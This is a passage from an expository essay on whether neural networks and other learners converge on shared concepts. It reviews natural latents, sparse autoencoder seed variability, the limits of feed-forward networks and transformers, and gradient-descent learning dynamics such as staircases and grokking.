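Two learners share a symbol only if they draw the same boundary, so that both apply the symbol to the same signals. They could do this with very different geometries, as two analysts can recognise the same ships by different sounds. Similar geometry does help when signals fall into separate groups. If no colours existed between 40 and 60, the two learners would agree about every colour. The case for convergence is therefore strongest for categories with clear gaps between them, provided no later signal falls into a gap.

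*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar criticism using what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a learner also responds to mules with its symbol for horses, the symbol might mean "horse" and the learner is sometimes wrong, or it might mean "horse or mule" and the learner is right each time. Finding a similar internal arrangement in another network does not show which meaning is correct. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes whether representations are alike from whether they are accurate. Two networks trained on the same internet data could share its errors.

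### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be certain that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model, however that model works. They study latents, which are quantities that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two pieces of data, X1 and X2, but use different latents to explain them. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

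P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).

This means that for someone who knows Λ, X1 gives no further information about X2. The second condition is redundancy, which means that either piece of data is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately natural. An observer can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas and, once they know it, can learn almost nothing more about the motion of the molecules in one portion by observing the molecules in a distant one.

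The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Both pieces of data contain the redundant latent, so it is something they have in common. A mediating latent accounts for everything they have in common, since otherwise they would still be correlated given that latent. The mediating latent must therefore contain the redundant latent.

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's latent determines Alice's. If both are natural, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that if Alice's latent satisfies mediation and is determined by every mediating latent Bob could use, it must be natural. Bob could use X1 itself, which satisfies mediation because someone who knows X1 can learn nothing more about it from X2. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1 alone and, by the same argument, of X2 alone.

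Their worked example is a coin that Carol tosses in two batches of 1,000. At first, she considers every bias (probability of heads) from 0 to 1 equally likely. Given the bias, the batches are independent, which satisfies mediation exactly. The two batches also give nearly the same estimate of the bias. If the bias is 0.6, about 95% of batches will have between 570 and 630 heads. Carol can therefore work out the bias from either batch to within about three percentage points, but not exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but weakens mediation, because the batches still share information about the digits she dropped.

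Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler quantity, the median of a batch, which is the side that came up more often. The medians of the two batches differ only about 2% of the time, nearly always because the coin is close to fair. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the other, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem bounds the error at twice this amount, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

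Now suppose Alice thinks about the coin's bias and Bob thinks about the odds of heads. A bias of 0.6 is the same as odds of 3 to 2, so each can work out the other's quantity. If Bob instead uses a detailed physical description of the coin and how Carol tosses it, he can still work out Alice's bias, but Alice cannot recover his description from the bias.

The guarantee has several limits. Many sets of data have no natural latent, even approximately. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* describes a candidate latent that can be only so much worse than the best possible one, so if the candidate is poor enough, no good one exists. Alice and Bob must also already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the data into pieces. Finally, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still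 have to discover which words refer to which latents.

The theorem also does not fix the boundary of a symbol. Alice might call a coin "heads-heavy" if its bias is above 0.5, and Bob only if it is above 0.6. Either batch is almost always enough to apply either definition, but Alice and Bob disagree about every coin in between, which is a tenth of all coins if every bias is equally likely. As with colours, the world determines the boundary only if there is a gap between the things being classified. If a mint made only coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, for example, Alice and Bob would never disagree.

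### Different features from the same network

If the structure of the data determined the categories, then two learners with the same design and the same data should certainly agree. Paulo and Belrose tested this with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split the activity inside a network into a list of features that people can interpret. An autoencoder approximates each activity vector x as

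x ≈ z1 · d1 + z2 · d2 + z3 · d3 + …,

where each d is the direction of one feature and each z is its strength. The list is much longer than the vector, but for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. One feature might respond only to percent signs, for example.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the activity of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using the weights that detect each feature and once using the direction it adds. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

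The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features when each had about 33,000 and the model was small (Pythia 160M), but only 30% when each had about 131,000 and the model was larger (Llama 3 8B). When autoencoders were trained on the small model with nine different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these features were not just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the autoencoder it was compared with had no similar feature.

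Longer training increased the overlap, as did a different way of keeping most feature strengths at zero. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training was robust to the random seed, and other studies with fewer features had found more than 90% of features in both autoencoders. But Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as the number of features grew, so more detailed dictionaries may differ more between seeds.

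Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reply that the features that reappear contribute far more than the others, which mostly respond to rare details of wording. They also found that the unstable features lie in regions of the activity space that are much the same for every seed. Much of the disagreement between seeds may therefore resemble that between two surveyors who describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

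This reply supports the claim that learners develop similar geometry better than the claim that they develop shared symbols. The surveyors can translate each other's coordinates, but "far north" and "far north-east" still cover different parts of the field. The differences between autoencoders' results show that the same signals can support several lists of categories that work about equally well. They do not show that two language models would use different categories, because autoencoders are researchers' instruments.

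### Predictors that do not need human categories

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that account for what different parts of the data have in common. A more powerful learner may have less reason to use them. For example, a system that could calculate the motion of every particle in a harbour could predict where each tug would go without ever treating a tug as one thing.

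Such a system could still learn to label ships correctly while people supplied the labels, by predicting the movements of the person typing them. Once nobody was typing, its use of "tug" would depend on whatever physical pattern it had been following, which might no longer have anything to do with ships. One reply is that the system should become good at getting from particles to words, because it has to do this repeatedly during training to give any labels at all. But that skill covers the situations in training, and the objection is about other situations.

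The theorem about natural latents gives a partial answer. A complete description of the particles satisfies mediation, so it determines every natural latent, including the temperature of a gas. The system's model therefore contains the information that people use, but nothing guarantees that the system calculates it or connects it to the word "temperature".

No real learner can simulate a harbour particle by particle, and existing networks differ from people less than such a learner would. *Asking without Telling* (2020) extracted categories from two early language models, BERT and ELMo. Some matched familiar distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, were absent from the linguists' labels.

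An observer can also make good predictions from an agent's symbols without sharing the agent's categories. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) imagines an agent that feels fear and disgust together only in the cold. It has symbols for fear and disgust, but none for cold. An observer treats the combination as a single symbol meaning "cold" and uses it to predict the temperature correctly. The observer would conclude that the agent also has the concept of cold, although the concept exists only in the observer's model.

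## Can a finite code cover an endless range of signals?

All four views assume that some finite program can sort an endless range of signals correctly. The most obvious way to build one is to divide the signals into finitely many cells and store a symbol for each.

### Covering a space with cells

Suppose each signal is a single number between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of one pixel, and an error of up to 0.1 is acceptable. Each cell can then extend 0.1 to either side of its centre, so five cells centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the whole interval.

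A greyscale picture with 100 pixels, each valued from 0 to 1, is a point in a 100-dimensional cube. If each cell contains the pictures that differ from its central picture by at most 0.1 at every pixel, covering the cube takes 5^100 cells, or about 8 × 10^69. No arrangement can use fewer, because each cell fills only 0.2^100 of the cube's volume. For a greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of cells has about 45,800 digits.

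A signal space with infinitely many dimensions may have no finite cover. For example, one-second pure tones at 1, 2, 3 and more cycles per second, each at distance 1 from silence, are all √2 (about 1.41) apart. A ball of radius 0.7 cannot contain two of them, so covering infinitely many tones takes infinitely many balls of that size. In practice, sensors avoid this problem by ignoring high frequencies. One second of sound below 1,000 cycles per second can be described by roughly 2,000 numbers.

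Even a complete cover may represent a concept poorly, because some cells contain both signals that belong to the concept and signals that don't. For example, suppose the concept is "average brightness above 0.5" for pictures with 100 pixels. The centres of most cells have an average brightness between 0.44 and 0.56, and every pixel can move by 0.1 within the cell, which moves the average by 0.1. More than 99.9% of the cells therefore contain both kinds of picture. A program that adds up the 100 values and compares the total with 50 still classifies every picture correctly, so the size of a cover doesn't indicate the length of the shortest program.

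### Why borders need jumps

A function is continuous if small enough changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. No useful classifier of sounds can be continuous all the way from signal to symbol. Suppose f assigns 0 to tankers and 1 to tugs, and let a be a recording of a tanker and b a recording of a tug. The two can be mixed in any proportion:

(1 − s) · a + s · b

As s rises from 0 to 1, the mixture changes gradually from a to b. If f were continuous and gave a the symbol 0 and b the symbol 1, it would have to output 0.5 for some mixture, but 0.5 is not one of the symbols. So a continuous f must give both recordings the same symbol. The same argument applies to any two signals with an unbroken path between them. If every pair of signals has such a path, a continuous function that outputs only separate symbols must give every signal the same one.

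A classifier's output therefore has to jump somewhere. In a neural network, the scores change continuously, and the jump comes from the last step, which picks the symbol with the highest score. Near the border between two symbols, two signals can get different symbols even though no sensor could tell them apart. No jump is needed if the signals fall into separate groups with nothing in between, as colours would if none existed between green and blue. A continuous function can then give each group its own symbol, because no continuous path leads from one group to the other.

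### Ignoring viewpoint and contrast

Much of the variety in signals comes from the conditions of observation. The same tug looks different from another angle or in weaker light. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under such changes. If a program can calculate one from a picture, a learner does not have to cover every angle and every kind of light separately.

Sundaramoorthi, Petersen and Soatto (2009), in *On the Set of Images Modulo Viewpoint and Contrast Changes*, constructed an invariant for smooth regions of images. They treat a region as a landscape in which brightness is height. A change of contrast stretches or squeezes the heights but keeps their order. They represent a change of viewpoint as a smooth, reversible warp that moves points around the image. If f is the original image, h the change of contrast and w the warp, the new image has brightness h(f(w(x))) at each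 point x.

Neither change affects how the contour lines connect. In a picture of a bright lamp and a dimmer one against a dark background, the contour lines near each lamp form small rings. At a lower brightness, the two sets of rings meet at a saddle, like the pass between two mountains, and below that level each ring surrounds both lamps. Sundaramoorthi and colleagues shrink every connected contour line to a point, which leaves a small tree with the saddle connected to the two peaks and to the background. They also record which points are brighter than which. The result is called an attributed Reeb tree.

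They prove that two pictures have equivalent trees exactly when some contrast change and some warp turn one picture into the other. The tree is also compact. If a picture has n peaks and pits, counting the background as one of them, it has n − 2 saddles. The tree then has 2n − 2 points and 2n − 3 connections. Storing every point, its height and every connection takes

(2n − 2) + (2n − 2) + (2n − 3) = 6n − 7

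entries, which is 11 for the two lamps.

This is consistent with the argument about jumps, because the theorem excludes borderline pictures. If the dimmer lamp fades into the glow of the brighter one, its peak eventually merges with the saddle and both disappear, which shrinks the tree from four points to two. The theorem excludes the picture at the exact moment of merging, so no continuous path through allowed pictures connects the two trees.

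Each tree is finite, but there are infinitely many trees, since a picture can have any number of peaks. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) restates the result and adds that every tree whose points have one or three connections matches some picture. A program could list these trees one by one, but a finite dictionary would have to group them.

The invariant also discards too much. When a camera moves around a rigid scene, only some warps are possible, but two of them in succession can combine into a warp that no single movement would produce. To get a set that includes all such combinations, Sundaramoorthi and colleagues had to allow every smooth warp that does not mirror the image. The invariant therefore ignores shape, so a tug and a tanker would get the same tree if their bright and dark patches connected in the same way. *The Reeb Transform* (2026) gives a similar example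 in three dimensions, where a solid cone and a hollow one have the same Reeb graph because every slice of either is in one piece. The theorem also requires smooth brightness with isolated peaks and pits, while photographs contain many edges and ridges.

The approach fails for occlusion, where one object hides another. Contrast changes and warps are reversible, so they sort pictures into separate families, but occlusion is not reversible. An invariant under occlusion must keep its value whenever an obstacle blocks part of the view. If a board slides in front of a tug until it fills the picture, the value must stay the same. The same is true if the board covers a tanker. Both pictures then show only the board, so the tug and the tanker must have had the same value from the start. The only invariant left is a constant, or as Achille and Soatto put it, the space of possibilities "collapses to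 a point".

A learner therefore has to work out which parts of a picture to ignore. A grid of 256 by 256 pixels has 2^65,536 possible sets of hidden pixels, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. A camera that can move around an obstacle makes the task easier, because it can record what the obstacle hides.

### Counting objects and images

Gold's learner needs a list of all possible concepts. Achille and Soatto are right that physical objects can be listed in this way, but their claim that the number of objects is "infinitesimal" compared with the number of images they can produce does not hold up.

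Their argument uses the Bekenstein bound, a limit from physics on how much information an object can contain. For an object with mass m in kilograms and radius r in metres, the limit is

H = 2.57 × 10^43 · m · r bits.

They compare this with the number of possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, which they give as 10^150,000. That figure is too low, because each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of images is 256^(3 × 65,536), or about 10^473,000. Their figure is closer to the number of greyscale images of that size.

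This correction alone would help their case. The more serious mistake is that they compare a number of bits with a number of images. H bits can distinguish 2^H different objects, so a fair comparison looks like this:

| | Bits to specify one | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image of 256 by 256 pixels | about 1.6 million | about 10^473,000 |
| Object of 1 kg with a radius of 1 m | up to 2.57 × 10^43 | up to about 10^(7.7 × 10^42) |

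By this count, possible objects far outnumber single images. Many different objects must therefore produce the same image, and specifying one object completely could take more than 10^37 images. The bound includes microscopic differences that no camera would show, so it greatly exaggerates the number of objects that matter to a learner. Sequences of images can be of any length, so their number is unlimited. Neither point makes the original comparison valid.

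The claim that objects can be listed still holds because it does not depend on which number is larger. If every object has a finite description in bits, a program can go through all one-bit descriptions, then all two-bit descriptions, and so on, and eventually reach each one. Gold's learner would also need a way to calculate which images each description allows. Achille and Soatto also suggest a simpler approach, considering only objects that people have names for. In their appendix, they agree with the complaint that counting arguments are futile when the numbers are this large.

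A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, so any concept has a finite code in the form of a table that records whether the concept applies to each possible image. The table would be too large to store, and most concepts have no code that is much shorter. A table of N bits can represent 2^N different concepts, but fewer than 2^(N − 10) programs are more than ten bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one concept in a thousand can have such a program. A concept has a usable code only if it has some regularity, as "average brightness above 0.5" does.

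### Even and odd numbers

Some concepts that a very short program can compute cannot be represented by a particular type of network. Achille and Soatto prove that no feed-forward network with standard activations can separate even from odd over all whole numbers. In a feed-forward network, information passes through the layers once and never returns to an earlier one. The network receives the number's magnitude as a single value, such as 6 or 7, and should output at least 0.5 for even numbers and below 0.5 for odd ones.

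If the network uses the non-linear function max(0, z), the proof needs only straight lines:

1. Each unit in the first layer outputs a straight line with at most one bend. With m units, the bends divide the number line into at most m + 1 stretches, and every output is straight within each stretch.
2. The next layer adds these lines together, which gives straight lines again, and each of its units adds at most one bend per stretch. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of stretches by at most m + 1.
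3. After L layers there are at most (m + 1)^L stretches. This number is finite, so there is a last bend, and beyond it the output is a single straight line.
4. A straight line that is not flat crosses 0.5 only once, and a flat one never does. Beyond some number C, the output therefore stays on one side of 0.5.
5. Even and odd numbers keep alternating beyond C, so the network gets every second one wrong.

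A network with three layers of 100 units has at most 101^3 = 1,030,301 stretches, so it must make a mistake before it gets much past a million.

Other common activations, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), produce curves instead of straight lines. For these, Achille and Soatto use a theorem from model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. If a finite formula states a condition on a number x using only addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function, the numbers that satisfy the condition form a finite collection of intervals and single points. A feed-forward network with these activations is a formula of this kind, so the numbers it classifies as even form such a collection. Its answer therefore never changes beyond the last endpoint, and the proof ends as before.

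The same reasoning works for signals with many dimensions. The signals that such a network assigns to a concept form a finite number of pieces, each of which could shrink smoothly to a point. Achille and Soatto call these concepts "trivial", which is misleading because a concept made of a million separate regions with complicated shapes would also count as trivial.

### Ways around the theorem

A network can succeed if the numbers have an upper limit. Suppose the limit is 2^20, or 1,048,576. Divide the input by this number, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and then apply the following function twenty times:

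t(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2)

Each fold doubles any x up to ½ and turns a larger x into 2 − 2x, so both halves of the interval end up covering the same range. In a smaller version with a limit of 8 and three folds, the number 6 is first divided by 8 to give 6/8, which the folds turn into 4/8, then 1, then 0. The number 3 starts as 3/8 and becomes 6/8, then 4/8, then 1. Even numbers always end at 0 and odd numbers at 1, so subtracting the result from 1 gives the required output. Twenty folds take only 40 units. Above the limit, the network classifies every number as even, so it is right half the time.

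The form of the input matters too. If a number arrives as a string of digits, a network that looks only at the last digit is right about every number, however long. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that on strings of 0s and 1s these networks are at least as powerful as circuits of threshold gates, which switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. Achille and Soatto acknowledge the last-digit solution but say an engineer would have to build it in, because a generic network could not learn it with current methods. Their objection is about training and doesn't affect what a network can represent.

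The theorem also doesn't cover sine activations, because a sine wave crosses zero infinitely often. A single unit that computes cos(πx), which is a shifted sine, gives 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one. But this requires the exact value of π. With 3.14159 instead, the wave drifts out of step with the integers, and the answers start to go wrong at about 592,000.

Recurrence, where a network feeds its output back in as input, is a more robust solution. Achille and Soatto describe a recurrent network that determines whether a whole number is odd or even. It stores a counter, a flag and a stop signal. At every step it subtracts 1 from the counter and switches the flag between 0 and 1. For the number 3, the counter goes 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 and the flag goes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The network stops after four steps, and a final flag of 0 means the number is odd. The same few weights work for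 every whole number, though a number near a million takes about a million steps.

The upper limit is the exception that matters for most sensors, because a pixel cannot be brighter than its maximum level. A concept could still alternate infinitely often below that limit, as "the whole-number part of 1/x is even" does between 0 and 1, but near zero it switches between true and false at values too close together for any sensor to distinguish. The theorem therefore does not show that a feed-forward network cannot represent "tug" for pictures of a fixed size. It is more relevant to signals without a fixed length, such as a continuous stream of sound, where a system may have to carry information forward indefinitely.

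### What universal approximation guarantees

The even-number theorem seems to conflict with a well-known result that neural networks are universal approximators. For any continuous function g, any closed and bounded region C and any tolerance ε above zero, there is a network f such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in C.

The two results are compatible because the approximation theorem allows a different network for each region C and guarantees nothing outside C. Some network works for any given limit, but no single network works for all limits. The folding network, for example, needs 40 units for numbers up to about a million and 60 for numbers up to about a billion.

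Achille and Soatto explain the conflict in the same way, but they apply the approximation theorem directly to a deciding program, whose output is either 0 or 1. This is not quite right for continuous signals, because the network's output is a continuous function and cannot jump from near 0 to near 1 at the concept's border. A network can still classify correctly everywhere except in a thin strip around the border, and a larger network can make the strip thinner.

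They also discuss neural radiance fields, networks that store a scene and produce views of it from new positions. They think these networks only interpolate between photographs and cannot capture the true scene, partly because the networks are feed-forward. For a scene of limited size, the greater difficulty is that a finite set of photographs is compatible with many different scenes. The type of network matters less, because a large enough feed-forward network can approximate such a scene as closely as anyone likes away from sharp edges.

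### What transformers can compute

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can be feed-forward or recurrent in effect, depending on how people use them. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position collect information from the others. Position i receives the weighted average

y(i) = a(i,1) · v(1) + a(i,2) · v(2) + … + a(i,n) · v(n),

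where v(j) is a vector calculated from position j, and the weights a(i,j) are positive and add up to 1. The number of layers stays the same however long the input is, so a transformer that answers immediately can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits of logic gates. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input, for example as its square or cube. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in AC0 if it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If the number of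 bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems in TC0.

To decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, a transformer can give every position equal weight and check whether the average is above ½. With 1,001 digits, the averages closest to ½ are 500/1,001 and 501/1,001, which differ by less than 0.001. Each time the length doubles, the transformer needs about one more bit of precision to tell these averages apart, so any fixed number of bits is eventually too few.

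Many natural problems probably lie outside TC0. One is finding the final order of five cups after a long series of swaps, which seems to require following the swaps through more stages as the series grows. But as of August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody had proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) mentions some limits that do not depend on this open question. They apply to transformers in which each position receives information only from earlier ones, and they depend on the product of the number of attention heads, the length of the vectors and the number of bits of precision.

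The limits change when a transformer writes intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. It produces one token, adds it to the input, runs again on the longer sequence, and so on. This gives it a form of recurrence. For an input of length n, and with precision that grows logarithmically, the results are as follows:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
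| About n | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that takes much more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything that any computer program can solve |

The proofs show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Each new token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up all the movements so far, which gives the machine's position. It then finds the last time the machine was at that position and reads what the machine wrote there.

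Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that transformers can solve new problems when given even slightly more steps. For example, on inputs of length n, they can solve some problems with about n^1.01 steps that they cannot solve with about n. Comparing transformers with Turing machines had already shown a much wider gap, between n and n^9. To narrow it, Le and colleagues assume, for contradiction, that n and n^1.01 steps are equally powerful. Adding blank symbols to an input makes it longer, so the same number of steps becomes a smaller power of its length. This lets them show that n^1.01 and n^1.02 steps would also be equally powerful, then n^1.02 and n^1.03, and so on up to n^9, which contradicts the wider gap.

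Transformers can get the same power in other ways. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that weights with three possible values are enough if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the running time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run the same layers repeatedly without writing tokens. These can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, using as many repetitions as the chain has steps.

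All these results assume that the input already consists of tokens. Achille and Soatto object that treating pixels as tokens would make even a 256 by 256 image many millions of tokens long, but such an image has 65,536 pixels and 196,608 colour values. If a polynomial-time program can recognise a concept from these values, some transformer with enough intermediate steps can too.

Achille and Soatto also write that transformers cannot encode "hard subset selection", which means choosing the relevant data when most of it is misleading, and which they consider necessary for dealing with occlusion. This claim is too strong if it is about what transformers can represent. Suppose 30 of 100 points lie on a line and the rest are scattered at random. A program can draw a line through each of the 4,950 pairs of points and count how many other points lie close to it. The work grows roughly as the cube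 of the number of points, so a transformer with polynomially many steps can do the same. Harder versions, with more unknowns than the slope and position of a line, may take far longer, but that would be true for any program. Their evidence is that nobody had trained a network to replace this kind of search in general, but the right weights could exist even if training had failed to find them.

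## Does training by small steps reach the concept?

Achille and Soatto argue that gradient descent can fail to learn fairly simple concepts even when the right weights exist. But a method with no guarantee of success may still work almost every time. Showing that training usually fails would require evidence from training runs or a proof about a particular kind of concept.

### Memorising and capturing

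A network with more weights than training examples can usually bring its training loss to zero. Achille and Soatto therefore worry about whether it does so by capturing the concept behind the examples or by storing them one by one, not about whether training will get stuck at a high loss.

To compare these outcomes, Achille and Soatto treat training as minimising a quantity that they borrow from physics, the free energy:

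F(w) = L(w) − T · S(w)

L is the training loss. S is the entropy, which here means negative complexity, so −S is roughly the amount of information the weights store. T is the temperature, or the amount of noise in training. Engineers raise T by taking longer steps or by estimating each gradient from fewer examples. In effect, the formula adds T to the loss for every unit of stored information.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the loss starts at 1. Storing one example takes 10 units of information and lowers the loss by 0.001. Capturing the concept takes 20 units and removes the whole loss, but the loss doesn't fall until all 20 are in place. If T is 0.00005, the information stored for one example adds 0.0005 to F and the drop in loss subtracts 0.001, so F falls at once. Storing all the examples lowers F from 1 to 0.5. Capturing the concept would lower it to 0.001, but F would first rise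 from 1 to 1.001.

This rise is a barrier, and in Achille and Soatto's picture only noise can carry the training over it. The average time needed is of the order of

τ = e^(ΔF/T),

where ΔF is the height of the barrier. In the example, ΔF/T is 20, which gives about 4.9 × 10^8 steps. If the concept instead had four parts of 5 units, each of which lowered the loss as soon as it was complete, training would face four barriers of 5. Crossing them would take 4 × e^5, or about 600 steps in all.

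More noise discourages memorising but does not shorten the wait. If T were four times as high, storing an example would add a penalty of 0.002 and save only 0.001, so there would be no net gain from storing it. The barrier would also be four times as high, so ΔF/T would still be 20. With less noise, the barrier is lower, but the random jumps are smaller and memorising carries a smaller penalty.

Achille and Soatto think that the concepts networks learn well have a structure that allows progress in steps. Their example is telling aeroplanes from cartoon characters. The amount of blue in a picture helps at first, because many pictures of aeroplanes show the sky. Simple shapes then separate aeroplanes from blue cartoons. An aeroplane with cartoon characters painted on it requires something more elaborate, but by then the network can build on colour and shape.

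All this is closer to an analogy than to a tested theory. Achille and Soatto sketched their curves for loss, complexity and free energy rather than plotting them from data, and they label them a cartoon. They also concede that stochastic gradient descent is not strictly local, since a single step can be arbitrarily large, though with vanishingly small probability. They had no way to describe which concepts can be learned in steps and left that as an open problem.

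### Hidden bits and staircases

Other researchers have studied a problem in which finding part of the answer does not improve the learner's predictions. Each input is a string of n values, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner is not told which k values count. This is called a sparse parity, because the label depends only on whether the number of −1s among those k values is even or odd. If three values count and the learner has found two of them, its predictions are still no better than tossing a coin.

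With n = 50 values, of which k = 3 count, there are 19,600 possible choices. Each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 20 random examples leave only the right choice about 98% of the time. If the labels contain no errors, a standard method for solving linear equations also finds the answer quickly. Gradient descent is much slower. With a constant level of noise, the number of steps it needs grows as n to a power proportional to k, whatever the network.

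In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 network configurations on strings of up to 30 values, only two to four of which determined the correct answer. With a suitable step size, nearly every configuration solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. In most cases, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly dropped.

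Barak and colleagues give good evidence that this is not a random jump over a barrier, though it looks like one. If the weights wandered until they found a solution by chance, some runs would succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, and much less on which random examples the network received. Their explanation is that the gradient is slightly different for the values that count from the start, and training gradually amplifies this difference. The network makes steady progress, but the error does not reflect it until near the end.

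So the formula e^(ΔF/T) may correctly predict that the wait can be very long, but the wait in this problem has a different cause. It also quickly becomes impractical as the parity grows. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 values out of 1,000, and gradient descent has no realistic chance of finding the right ones. Training on large parities therefore normally fails, even though a small network could represent the answer.

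Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, found what makes some functions of this kind much easier than others. They compare two functions of the same four variables, hidden among d variables that each take the value +1 or −1:

f(x) = x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 + x1·x2·x3·x4

g(x) = x1·x2·x3·x4

For g, knowing any three of the variables does not help predict the output. For f, x1 alone helps, because the average output is 1 when x1 is 1 and −1 when x1 is −1. Once the network uses x1, the term x1·x2 makes x2 easier to find, and so on. Abbe and colleagues call f a staircase.

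They measure the difference by the "leap" of a function. For each ordering of the function's terms, they count how many new variables each term adds and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest value this largest count can have across all orderings. The staircase f has a leap of 1 and g has a leap of 4. For x1 + x1·x2·x3 + x2·x3·x4·x5·x6·x7, the terms add one, two and four new variables, so the leap is also 4.

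Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps grows as

d^max(leap − 1, 1),

apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 variables and ignoring constants, that is about 100 steps for f and a million for g. A product of eight variables would take 10^14 steps, but adding the product of the first four as a separate term would reduce this to a million.

They proved a version of the conjecture for networks with two layers, normally distributed data and a restricted family of functions. For the proof, they changed the training procedure, for example by training one layer at a time. They also simulated ordinary training with 100 variables and terms of increasing length. The error fell in separate drops with a plateau before each, as the theory predicts.

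For simple data of this kind, the leap provides the measure that Achille and Soatto lacked. The two results also have a similar form, since 100^3 equals e^13.8 and g therefore corresponds to a barrier of about 14. But the theory assumes that the input variables are independent, and neighbouring pixels or successive moments of sound are closely related, so it cannot be used to calculate the leap of "tug".

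### Outliers and hidden surfaces

Achille and Soatto's example of a concept without steps is hard subset selection, such as fitting a line when most of the points are misleading. Engineers usually do this with an algorithm called RANSAC, which tests lines through randomly chosen pairs of points instead of trying every pair. If 30 of 100 points lie on the line, a random pair will both be on it about 9% of the time, so RANSAC needs about 11 tries on average. For a model that takes eight points to fit, it would need more than 15,000 tries.

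Achille and Soatto consider this kind of search necessary for dealing with occlusion. They remarked that, as of 2022, nobody had trained a network to replace it in general, but that doesn't prove it can't be done.

Networks have since taken over some of this work. VGGT, a transformer from 2025, estimates camera positions and the shape of a scene directly from photographs, where earlier software typically used RANSAC to discard false matches. CoTracker (2023) follows points through a video and estimates when something hides them. These systems are strong evidence that training can cope with outliers and occlusion in ordinary scenes, though neither is a general replacement for RANSAC, so the narrow claim may still hold. Training probably copes because such scenes offer intermediate steps. A false match often looks slightly wrong by itself, whereas a random point near a line does not.

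### Learning long after memorising

A network can keep learning after it has memorised its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small datasets generated by fixed rules. In some cases, a network fitted its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on the rest, then became perfect on the rest after much more training. Power and colleagues called this "grokking" and found that smaller datasets required more training before it happened.

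A small enough table can provide a clear case of capture. For instance, the sums of two hours on a twelve-hour clock form a table of 144 entries. If a network learns from half of them and then gets the rest right, it is correct on the whole range, which anyone can check.

*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to a mismatch between the training loss and the loss on new examples. When the weights are large, many settings fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Training reaches such a setting quickly, then moves slowly towards smaller weights, where the network also does well on new examples. The paper also reports grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a slightly unusual set-up, and the effect was weaker than on datasets generated by rules.

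A network that has memorised its training examples can still move on to a general solution, a change known as grokking. This weakens the part of Achille and Soatto's account that describes memorising as the only option left to a learner that cannot cross the barrier. Power and colleagues show that grokking can happen, but not that it usually does, and we cannot tell from a training loss of zero whether more training would help.

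### Inputs longer than those in training

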